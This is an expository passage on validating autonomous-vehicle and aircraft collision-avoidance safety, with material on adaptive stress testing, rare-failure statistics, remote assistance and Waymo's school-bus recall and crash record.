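Run B scores better than run A, so the algorithm explores more changes of pace. Run D is about 2,800 times as likely as run C, so it is much more useful to an engineer. Without the reward for likelihood, the search could settle on pedestrians who throw themselves under the wheels, a collision no vehicle could avoid.

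Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA, which was still developing the system, supplied the software in compiled form. The researchers took 100 starting situations for two aircraft from a statistical model of US air traffic, built from radar data. The algorithm influenced how the simulated pilots flew, but they always obeyed the system's instructions, five seconds after the first and three seconds after later ones. Each search ran 2,000 simulations of up to 50 steps. A simulation counted as a failure if the aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

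Eighteen of the 100 searches found a failure. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during a pilot's five-second delay. The pilot then obeyed an instruction to climb, but by then was below the other aircraft and climbed towards it. The system reversed its advice too late to help.

The 18% isn't a failure rate, because the researchers chose starting situations likely to lead to a near collision and the algorithm then searched for chance events that would cause one. In nearly six million simulated encounters, another version of ACAS X had a near collision in about one of every 5,700. The other 82 searches don't prove safety either, because the algorithm may have missed a failure, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge.

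"Likely" also means likely according to the statistical model. In several of the failures, a pilot manoeuvred against the instruction before obeying it, which pilots don't normally do. This happened because the simulated pilots kept flying their original plan during the delay, whatever the instruction was. In another failure, one aircraft turned unusually fast while the other descended steeply. Lee and colleagues call that combination operationally very unlikely, yet its probability density was 12 times that of the altitude-crossing case. The comparison is rough because the two cases started from different positions. Even so, someone who knows the field has to review the results before engineers act on them.

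Later work has changed the algorithm and the reward. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) replaced the original tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found more likely failures with less computation. The original reward did not account for how severe a failure was, so *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) added a reward for severity.

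In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) steer several simulated ships at once towards a ship with a collision-avoidance system. Their reward discourages abrupt course changes so that the steered ships behave plausibly. They report that the trained algorithm could also be made effective against a different version of the collision-avoidance system, which would help a team that has to test a new software release every few weeks.

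### Deciding which cases matter

These methods can produce more cases than a team can fix. For each case, the team should ask whether it is inside the operational design domain (ODD), whether it could really happen, how often it arises, how severe a failure would be, and what the correct response is. The table applies these questions to five shuttle cases, with invented frequencies and severities. The fourth column assumes that the shuttle mishandles the case every time.

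| Case | Inside the ODD? | How often | Deaths per hour | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person carrying a large mirror | Yes | Once in 50,000 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Give way |
| Police officer waves the shuttle through a red light | Yes | Once in 2,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Undecided |
| Hailstorm | No | Once in 5,000 hours | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | Stop safely |
| Student in a stop-sign T-shirt | Yes | Once in 20,000 hours | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Treat as any other pedestrian |
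| Pedestrian running at 60 km/h | – | Never | 0 | None needed |

The mirror comes first because it alone would cause twice as many deaths per hour as the shuttle's total budget of 10⁻⁷ allows. The T-shirt can wait, assuming the worst result is an unnecessary stop. If the shuttle failed to recognise the student as a pedestrian, the T-shirt would rank much higher. The hailstorm stays on the list although it is outside the ODD, because the shuttle still has to stop safely.

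The police officer case is different because the next step is to write a requirement specifying whether the shuttle should obey the officer. Without one, developers can't label training examples and testers can't say what counts as a pass.

An event's severity rating should reflect the harm it could have caused. Koopman argues that a potentially severe event is a safety issue even when nobody is hurt, because "getting lucky doesn't scale". A car that passes a stopped school bus on an empty street may have the same fault as one that passes while a child is crossing.

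### Choosing a remedy

Developers have four main remedies, and each works only under certain conditions.

| Remedy | Conditions it needs |
|---|---|
| Retraining | Missing examples or wrong labels caused the mistake, and the team can obtain realistic examples |
| Narrowing the ODD | The vehicle or its operator can tell in time that the condition applies, and the service can manage without it |
| Adding a separate safeguard | A simple rule gives the right response, the safeguard doesn't share the model's blind spot, and it rarely raises false alarms |
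| Asking a human | The vehicle can tell that it is unsure and can wait safely for an answer |

Narrowing the operational design domain is usually the quickest fix. Waymo did this twice in 2026 while it worked on its software. After the flooded-road problem, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps, and all the affected cars had the changes by 20 April, according to NHTSA. It also restricted freeway driving after its cars entered closed construction zones. A weather limit can rely on forecasts, so it can keep a car away from a flood it couldn't handle.

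A separate safeguard has to work in the edge case it is meant to cover. If a camera can't detect a person behind a mirror, emergency braking based on lidar might also miss that person, because the mirror reflects the laser light away from the sensor. A team would have to test the lidar system with real mirrors before relying on it as a backup.

Remote human help is too slow for sudden events. In the earlier cut-in example, the shuttle had 1.64 seconds to avoid a collision. Koopman estimates that a remote assistant could need tens of seconds or longer just to understand a complex scene. Remote help suits a vehicle that has already stopped or can stop safely while it waits.

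A team can combine remedies, for example by narrowing the ODD today and lifting the restriction once a retrained model has passed its tests. (Whether a long series of such repairs lowers the total risk depends on how many rare hazards remain.)

### Testing the fix

Suppose the developers film people carrying mirrors, retrain the detector, and replay the scene it failed. They learn little if it passes, because the model may have adapted only to that scene. They need variations, with mirrors of other sizes and angles, different reflections and lighting, and people carrying panes of glass or framed pictures, and they should keep some of these out of the training data. They also need scenes with mirrors but no people, such as a mirror leaning against a van. Without these, the shuttle may start braking for every reflection.

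Testing only the hardest version of a scenario isn't enough. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds that passing a critical test generally doesn't guarantee that an automated driving system will pass easier ones, although engineers often assume it does. A shuttle might brake at once for a pedestrian who appears 36 metres ahead but hit one who appears at 50 metres, because at the longer distance it first tries to steer around her.

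Every fix also needs testing on old cases, since a change that helps with mirrors could harm the detection of cyclists. Retesting past failures catches only problems that are already known. To look for others, Lee and colleagues use a differential version of adaptive stress testing. It runs the old and new software in two copies of the simulator, driven by the same random numbers, and rewards the algorithm for finding situations where the new version fails and the old one doesn't.

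### Waymo and the school buses

Passing a stopped school bus with its stop arm extended is illegal in all 50 US states. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of why its cars did so. Waymo had programmed them not to block "priority vehicles", including buses. The problem began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Afterwards, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the path.

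The car was already yielding to the school bus but then wrongly gave priority to a conflicting goal, so more pictures of school buses wouldn't have removed this fault. A stored test with a stopped bus might have caught it before release, provided the test ran long enough to check that the car stayed stopped.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then proceeds. Waymo later identifies this as the first known case |
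| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Atlanta |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all the affected cars, giving priority to staying stopped |
| Early December | Waymo collects data with buses from the Austin school district |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 11, 13 and 19 December; 12 January 2026 | Austin records further violations |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a review of whether the fix was adequate |

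The Austin district complained on 20 November that five violations had followed Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some cars didn't receive the update until 17 November, which weakens the five violations as evidence against the fix. The late updates can't explain the violations in December and January.

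The data collection looks like a direct test of whether more data fixes a known problem. The district lent Waymo its parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers, and Waymo brought two cars for a four-hour session. "After that, they had another two or three violations," said Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transportation. Koopman cites the *Wired* report on this episode.

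It was a poor test of retraining, though. In January, Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that the session had covered "various light patterns and conditions" and that it was still reviewing what it had learned (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*). The cars that passed buses in December may therefore not have been trained on the new data. A few hours in a parking lot also can't include much of the variety of real streets, such as heavy traffic or a bus half hidden behind a truck. And examples of light patterns help a car recognise a bus's signals, but the recall described a different fault.

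The violation on 12 January had a different cause. A remote assistant wrongly told the car that it wasn't facing a school bus with active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, adds that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. In all, the Waymo car and five ordinary passenger vehicles passed the bus.

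The Austin counts suggest a modest improvement at most. The school district documented 19 violations between the start of the school year in August and late November. Topka (2025) cited that figure in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* when she asked Waymo, on NHTSA's behalf, about a fix and a recall. By mid-January the total was 24. Allowing for holidays, the rate fell from about one and a half violations per school week before the complaint to about one after it. With only five later violations, the difference could easily be due to chance.

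NHTSA's newer review covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the period after it was much longer. In a hypothetical case with 20 incidents in the 9 weeks before a fix and 30 in the 36 weeks after it, 60% of the incidents come after the fix, even though the weekly rate falls by more than half. NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026.

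A lack of citations is weaker evidence of safe driving where school buses have no cameras. All 519 of Austin's school buses have them, but Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, argues that there are probably other cases in places whose buses don't. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it thought similar incidents had very likely already happened, because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

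Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo said in December 2025 that the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, conceded to Fox 7 Austin that 24 violations were few compared with the more than 7,000 the district had issued. But about 98% of the people cited in the first semester didn't receive a second citation, while Waymo's cars kept repeating the mistake.

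Neither comparison shows whether Waymo's cars or human drivers are safer. Waymo's cars committed about 0.3% of the violations, which is better than average only if they made up more than 0.3% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. A fleet running the same software resembles one driver with 24 citations, as in Pickford's comparison, but it encounters far more school buses than any person does.

The district also asked Waymo to narrow the ODD by not operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. on school days until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. The restriction would have been easy to apply because the cars wouldn't have had to recognise anything. But it would have removed them even from streets without school buses, and Waymo says they have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. If that is right, some of the trips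 people took instead would have been more dangerous.

A safeguard specific to school buses would probably have cost less. After stopping for a school bus, a car could stay put until the bus drives off, regardless of its other goals. The car would have to recognise a school bus but not interpret its lights. If the bus broke down, the car would wait until a person checked the scene and released it. This rule would have kept a car in place in one of the Austin incidents, where it stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was still crossing.

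### Relying on remote assistants

Koopman argues that developers won't be able to train vehicles to handle the full heavy tail of rare situations in the foreseeable future, so robotaxis depend on remote human assistants. Koopman doesn't think robotaxis are viable without these assistants outside tightly constrained conditions. In Koopman's view, companies understate this dependence when they present remote assistance as optional advice. The January incident supports Koopman on that point, because the car waited for the assistant's answer and then acted on it.

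Remote help works only if the vehicle can detect when it needs help, the assistant understands the scene and what led up to it, and there is enough time and control to resolve the situation. The operator also has to keep the assistants' mistakes rare. Detecting the need for help may be the hardest part, because learned models tend to be overconfident on inputs unlike their training data.

Suppose the shuttle would mishandle 1,000 situations on its own. It refers 900 of them to the assistants, who get one in 50 wrong. That leaves 18 failures from wrong answers and 100 from situations the shuttle didn't refer. Perfect assistants would reduce the total only from 118 to 100, so the operator would gain more by improving how reliably the shuttle detects when it needs help.

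Koopman considers it unreasonable to expect a car to catch an assistant's mistake about a traffic light before the car accelerates. There is more time at a stopped school bus. Waiting unnecessarily delays the car by a minute or so, while driving on wrongly could kill a child, so an operator could require two assistants to agree before the car moves. If each is wrong once in 50 times and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong once in 2,500 times. The improvement would be smaller if both were looking at the same blurred picture.

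Staffing is another limit. If each of the 500 shuttles asks for help once every two hours and each request takes a minute, about four assistants are busy at any time, so a team of ten seems sufficient for normal demand. But if a power cut turns off the traffic lights and every shuttle asks at once, the last one waits 50 minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction. Koopman wants companies to plan for such surges, including those caused by disasters they haven't yet experienced, such as hurricanes and earthquakes.

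Some in the industry hope to reduce the need for help. Ed Olson, the chief executive of the automated-driving company May Mobility, agrees that collecting edge cases one by one doesn't work, because new ones keep appearing. He told Tech Brew that vehicles should reason about situations they have never encountered, as a newly licensed 16-year-old can. Jeremy Carlson, an analyst at S&P Global Mobility, expects end-to-end models to provide more of this ability. Even if Carlson is right, such models could still be hard to correct when they fail, as Koopman worries.

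Operators could test Olson's hope by publishing how often their vehicles request help and how often the vehicles make mistakes without requesting it. If the vehicles' reasoning is improving, requests per mile should fall while unassisted mistakes stay level or fall too. If requests fall but unassisted mistakes rise, the vehicles are becoming overconfident.

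## Estimating the rate of rare failures

A count of unassisted mistakes is of little use until a fleet has driven enough hours to make some. The shuttle's budget allows one death per ten million hours. A fleet of 500 shuttles drives about 2.2 million hours a year, so even if it caused deaths at three times the permitted rate, it would have a roughly even chance of completing its first year without one.

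### How many failure-free hours

Suppose a system fails with probability p in any given hour, independently of other hours. The probability of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. Setting this equal to 5% gives pn = −ln 0.05, or about 3. After n failure-free hours, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

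| Target | Failure-free evidence needed | Time for 500 shuttles |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ per hour | 30 million hours | About 14 years |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | About 1,400 years |
| 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per pedestrian crossing | 20 million crossings | About five and a half months |

The last row is the shuttle's allowance for pedestrians. The fleet meets 120,000 of them a day, so data is plentiful, but with one labelling error in 1,000 crossings, as in the earlier example, the tester will have to review about 20,000 apparent failures before concluding that none were real.

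"95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test this long with no failures would happen at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the system has a 95% chance of being safe. That probability would also depend on what people knew about the system before the test.

Each failure during the test raises the bound, to 4.7/n after one and 6.3/n after two. If one death occurs during a fleet's test to demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the test needs 47 million hours instead of 30 million.

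### When the rule doesn't apply

The rule assumes that failures are independent, that the system stays the same, and that test conditions match those in service. Fleets of learned systems tend to violate all three assumptions.

Failures are not independent because every shuttle runs the same software. Suppose the fleet runs for 364 days, or 2.18 million hours, without a failure. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.4 failures per million hours. The last day of the year-long test is Halloween, and costumes confuse the detector, causing 20 failures across the fleet in one evening. The rate for the year is then 9 per million hours, more than six times the bound. Koopman, Kane and Black list other events that could affect a whole fleet at once, including clock changes, wildfires and coordinated attacks on a security hole.

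Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, conclude that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic", because software with a high failure probability can still be very likely to pass a long test. According to *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), a system with no failures can sometimes deserve less confidence than one that has had some. One plausible reason is that a clean record may come from testing only in easy conditions.

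Software updates break the second assumption. In the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the engineer Les Chambers (2025) argued that changing a line of code or a parameter in a neural network invalidates any claim based on safe operating hours. Koopman (2025) wrote more cautiously that every software update "potentially" invalidates earlier experience. For example, Waymo's school-bus fault came with an update, so no number of correct stops before that update was evidence against the fault.

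If Chambers's position is applied strictly, a company that updates its software every week would have only a week of evidence. That is too harsh if most of the safety comes from a part that doesn't change, such as a simple emergency-braking system written by hand. But the company then has to show that this part catches the new version's mistakes.

The third assumption failed for the shuttle's tests, which were run at midday in June and so couldn't reveal its trouble with low sun. Ordinary software has the same problem, since an operating system can be reliable at one site and crash constantly at another.

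### Why testing alone can't reach one in a billion

Two papers from 1993 used this arithmetic to make a general argument. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system required to fail no more than once in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this requirement would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, testers would still expect to wait 114 years for a failure.

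Butler and Finelli also examined several ways around the problem. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an earlier experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as testers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the program would meet the requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years.

Testing faster than real time works for some systems. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. This could help with an emergency shutdown system that seldom has to act, but not with a flight-control computer that handles ten inputs a second or a pedestrian detector that processes twenty images a second.

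Three teams can also write the program separately, with the system using the majority output. If each version runs once a second, fails once in a million runs and fails independently of the others, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without independence, the failure probability could be as high as 1% per hour. The only direct way to check independence is to wait for two versions to fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system. When researchers compared 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, shared failures were much more common than they would have been if the versions had failed independently.

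Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a clean test. For someone who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ failure-free hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one. After a million failure-free hours, the shuttle fleet would have a 3% chance of completing the next 30 million without a failure.

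Both papers concern what anyone can demonstrate before a system enters service, and neither shows that such reliability is impossible to achieve. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini complained that readers had turned their argument into fixed numerical limits. The limit depends on the system and the evidence people can collect about it. A few lines of code in a reactor's protection system may allow a much stronger reliability claim than a large air traffic control system.

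Kalra and Paddock at RAND applied similar arithmetic to cars in 2016. US drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe (reported in Zhao, Salako and colleagues, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020). Measuring a rate like that to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 400 years to cover that distance.

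In the 2025 thread, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure "just silly" and asked why the calculation used only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day on 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini replied, in a message that Chambers quotes, that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass operation in the first place. Jones is right that a large fleet can collect the evidence faster, but Strigini's point also holds, because the public would be exposed to the risk before the evidence was complete.

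### What prior belief can add

Assessors already know something about a driverless vehicle before it goes on the road. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method Zhao and colleagues use, lets them take that knowledge into account without describing it in full. An assessor states one belief, such as "I am 90% sure that the failure rate is no higher than the design goal". Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

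When a test has no failures, the worst case is simple. Either the system only just meets its goal ε, or it is only just worse than the rate p that the assessor wants to claim. If θ is the initial belief that it meets the goal, then after n failure-free hours

odds that the claim is true = θ/(1 − θ) × e^((p − ε)n)

95% confidence requires odds of at least 19 to 1. Suppose the shuttle's design goal is 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour and the manufacturer wants to claim 10⁻⁷.

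| Initial belief that the shuttle meets its goal | Failure-free hours needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52 million |
| 50% | 30 million |
| 90% | 7.5 million |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is initially 50% sure of the claim needs as much evidence as the rule of three requires, while one who is already 95% sure needs none, because the initial belief is as strong as the conclusion. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars. The required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million for an assessor who is initially 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers, and rises to 476 million for one who is only 10% sure.

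The main dispute is therefore about what could justify a belief of 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest two sources: a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods, and the record of similar systems. There is an older objection to the second source. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n attempts, someone with no other information should expect the next attempt to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Reaching 90% therefore takes eight successes. For the shuttle, this would mean eight similar vehicles that each met a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, but no such vehicle has been driven far enough to show that it does.

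With this method, an assessor with a 90% initial belief needs 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, compared with 1.15 billion under the more usual assumption that all failure probabilities are equally likely at the start. No number of failure-free miles can support a claim that the rate is below the design goal, because the assessor never stated a belief about rates that low.

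Estimates of failure rates also depend on the quality of the records. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Suppose it makes four mistakes in 50,000 decisions. If the log doesn't record how many were needless interventions and how many were missed dangers, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be cautious. Classifying the mistakes is hard because, when the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out what would have happened if it hadn't braked.

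When a system is updated, the method gives the new version partial credit for the old version's miles. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim about human drivers. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the new version needs no further miles. At 99% certainty it needs 19 million, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure is more than the old version needed because an assessor who is only 80% sure has replaced the strong belief about the design goal with a weaker one.

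Another reply to the impossibility arguments is to require less evidence at first. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that a new type of airliner needs evidence only for its first six months with a small fleet. Those months then provide evidence for a larger fleet in the next six. Suppose the shuttle has a million failure-free hours and each stage adds a tenth to the total. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives it a 91% chance of completing any one stage without a failure. But reaching 30 million hours takes about 36 stages, and the chance of completing them all is still only about 3%. Expanding gradually doesn't make the shuttle safer, but it keeps the fleet small while there is little evidence and lets the operator stop after the first failure.

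### Why boundary tests need weights

The shuttle passed all 1,073 of its runs at and around its declared limits. We can't use the rule of three to conclude that it fails in at most 3/1,073, or 0.28%, of situations on the road, because the runs weren't a random sample of those situations. They came from 37 hand-picked points, 12 of them outside the operational design domain.

The error can go in either direction. If one pedestrian in 100 crosses in low sun and the detector misses every one of them, the shuttle's real failure rate is at least 1%, even though all 1,073 passes were genuine. Suppose instead that the shuttle had failed three of its 29 runs at 60 km/h in 2.5 mm of rain after dark. Pooling the runs again gives a failure rate of 0.28%, but if only one pedestrian in ten million steps out in those conditions, these failures add about 10⁻⁸ to the failure probability on the road.

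To get a field rate, the tester has to weight each condition by its exposure:

field failure probability = sum of (share of encounters in each condition × failure probability in that condition)

Boundary tests are informative when the condition they test is rare. Twenty-nine passes at one point put an upper bound of about 10% on the failure probability there. For the condition that one pedestrian in ten million meets, this limits the contribution to the field rate to about 10⁻⁸, well within the allowance of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Ordinary crossings make up nearly all the exposure, so 29 passes there limit the whole rate only to about 10%, far above the allowance.

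Twenty-nine passes don't even show that the shuttle meets the separate cap on failures within the rare condition. That cap doesn't depend on how often the condition occurs.

### Importance sampling

Simulators make it cheap to oversample dangerous situations and correct for it afterwards. This is importance sampling. Let f(x) be the probability of situation x in service and g(x) its probability in the simulation. Each failure then counts as f(x)/g(x) of a failure:

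estimated failure probability = (1/n) × sum of f(x)/g(x) over the runs that fail

Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 100,000 involves someone in a dark coat, at dusk, in the rain. The tester runs 10,000 simulated encounters, half of them of this kind, so each failure in that half has a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002. If the shuttle fails 50 of these 5,000 runs and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002/10,000, or 10⁻⁷ per encounter.

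With 50 failures, the sampling error is about 14%. Ordinary simulation would need around 500 million encounters to produce as many, so importance sampling has reduced the work by a factor of 50,000. (Adaptive stress testing also steers a simulator towards failures, but it looks for the likeliest one and doesn't estimate a rate.)

The saving depends on the tester having guessed correctly where the failures are, because the 14% error accounts only for the failures the tester looked for. The other 5,000 runs were ordinary encounters, each with a weight of about 2. A single failure among them would have added 2/10,000 to the estimate, making it about 2,000 times as high. By the rule of three, 5,000 runs without a failure can't exclude a failure probability of 0.06% in ordinary encounters, which is 4,000 times the shuttle's allowance.

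An event that the simulator can't produce contributes nothing to the estimate. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one pedestrian in a million carries a mirror and the detector always misses that person, but nobody modelled people carrying mirrors. The true failure probability is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, eleven times the estimate, and another million runs would only make the wrong answer more precise. *Coverage Driven Metrics* (Koopman, 2020) describes a self-driving test vehicle in Australia that misjudged its distance from kangaroos. Its software assumed that an animal's feet were on the ground, and even a billion simulated miles without kangaroos wouldn't have revealed the problem.

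Errors in the simulator or the exposure estimates directly affect the estimated failure rate. If real rain makes the shuttle fail ten times as often as simulated rain, the estimate is ten times too low. If people in dark coats are also ten times as common as the tester thinks, the estimate is 100 times too low.

Salako and Muhammad note that importance sampling and related methods typically need detailed data, a fully specified prior or a validated simulator. Littlewood and Strigini made a similar point in 2011, when fast computers had already made very long simulated tests practical. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the oracle can be trusted, rather than whether there are enough tests. If an assessor is only 95% sure of the simulator, a billion runs without a failure can't by themselves justify 99% confidence in the shuttle.

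Koopman, Kane and Black point out that simulation doesn't reduce the number of road miles needed to observe rare events, but it lets ordinary cars with human drivers record many of those miles. This is safer than putting an untested vehicle on the road to find out what it can't handle.

### A hundred hazards or a hundred thousand

The safety a company gains by fixing the hazards it finds depends on how many kinds of hazard there are. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, compares two vehicles after a billion miles of testing. Both start with one dangerous surprise per million miles, so each has about 1,000 during the test.

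| | First vehicle | Second vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of hazard | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind arises once in | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during the test | Almost certainly all 100, about ten times each | About 1,000, or 1% |
| Surprises after fixing every kind seen | Almost none | One per 1.01 million miles |

The second company has fixed nearly ten times as many problems as the first but has improved its vehicle by only 1%. Testing for another billion miles would improve the vehicle by about another 1%.

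Conventional software shows a milder version of this. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the average time between failures rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and 130th failures, but total testing time rose nearly 12-fold. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so later faults take longer to find, and fixing each one removes less risk. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

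These figures also hold only if every fix works. A fix can introduce a worse fault than the one it removed, and the only evidence that it hasn't is another long period without failures.

Real roads are probably somewhere between Koopman's two cases. Waymo encountered closed lanes and school buses repeatedly, as in the first case, but a company can't assume that its remaining hazards are as common.

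### Estimating hazards nobody has seen

The two vehicles have the same number of surprises but differ in how often each kind of hazard recurs. In the first vehicle's test, practically every kind turns up several times. In the second vehicle's test, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are of a kind that appears only once.

The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, uses this difference. If a tester has recorded N surprises and N₁ kinds of surprise have appeared exactly once, the probability that the next surprise is of a new kind is about N₁/N. This is 99% for the second vehicle and close to zero for the first.

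Dividing N₁ by the distance tested gives the rate of surprises of kinds not yet seen. For the second vehicle, N₁ is 990 over a billion miles, which gives a rate of one per 1.01 million miles. This matches the rate that remains after all the repairs, and the tester can calculate it without knowing that there are 100,000 kinds.

Suppose the shuttle fleet has 40 surprises in 200,000 hours, of 25 different kinds, 15 of which appeared only once. The chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is 15/40, or 38%, and new kinds arrive about once every 13,000 hours. The failure budget allowed an unlisted surprise about once every 17,000 hours, provided that slowing down was enough in 999 cases out of 1,000. New kinds therefore seem to arrive slightly more often than the budget allowed. But because 15 is a small count, the true interval could plausibly be anywhere from 8,000 to 24,000 hours.

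The estimate depends on how testers group the surprises. A mirror, a pane of glass and a framed picture may count as three new discoveries, or as one kind, "reflective objects", that has appeared three times. Testers should set the categories before counting, and a sensible rule is to group two surprises only if the same repair would handle both.

The estimate also covers only surprises that somebody noticed, in conditions like those of the test. The log may not include a pedestrian the shuttle never detected, and testers can't use a summer of driving to predict the new kinds of surprise that come with ice. The estimate doesn't measure how dangerous the next surprise will be.

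Koopman recommends tracking how often new kinds of edge case appear, but warns that a long gap doesn't mean none remain. By the rule of three, after a million miles without a new kind, they could still be appearing as often as once every 330,000 miles, at 95% confidence.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

Waymo has the largest public record for testing these methods. It reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares the cars' crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

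| Crashes | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 1,023 | About 182 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury at an intersection with another vehicle | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | 48% |

For injuries, the evidence is strong. A difference between 182 and 1,023 can't be luck, and the likely errors in the comparison are too small to reverse it. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Three serious crashes is a small number, but even a long-run average of nine over the same distance would be far below 58. (Waymo marks a case as unknown if it can't get the police report in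 time, so the count could rise.)

The reduction in front-to-rear collisions is probably smaller because human drivers run into the back of Waymo's cars, which the cars can do little to prevent. Research by the insurers' body IIHS supports the general result. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). But in Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers.

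The comparison is with all human drivers, including impaired ones. Waymo says nobody has good mileage data for unimpaired drivers alone, so the comparison doesn't directly show whether the cars meet the UN's standard of a competent and careful driver. It also measures the cars together with their remote assistants. Waymo counts only surface streets, so the result provides no evidence about closed freeway lanes. A crash count also leaves out a car that illegally passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

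Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At the 2013 national rate, about three deaths would be expected in Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If its cars had been in no fatal crashes, the upper bound on their rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, barely matching the national rate. With two fatal crashes, the upper bound would be 2.3. Even a fleet with one-fifth of the national rate would have had only a 55% chance of driving that far without a death.

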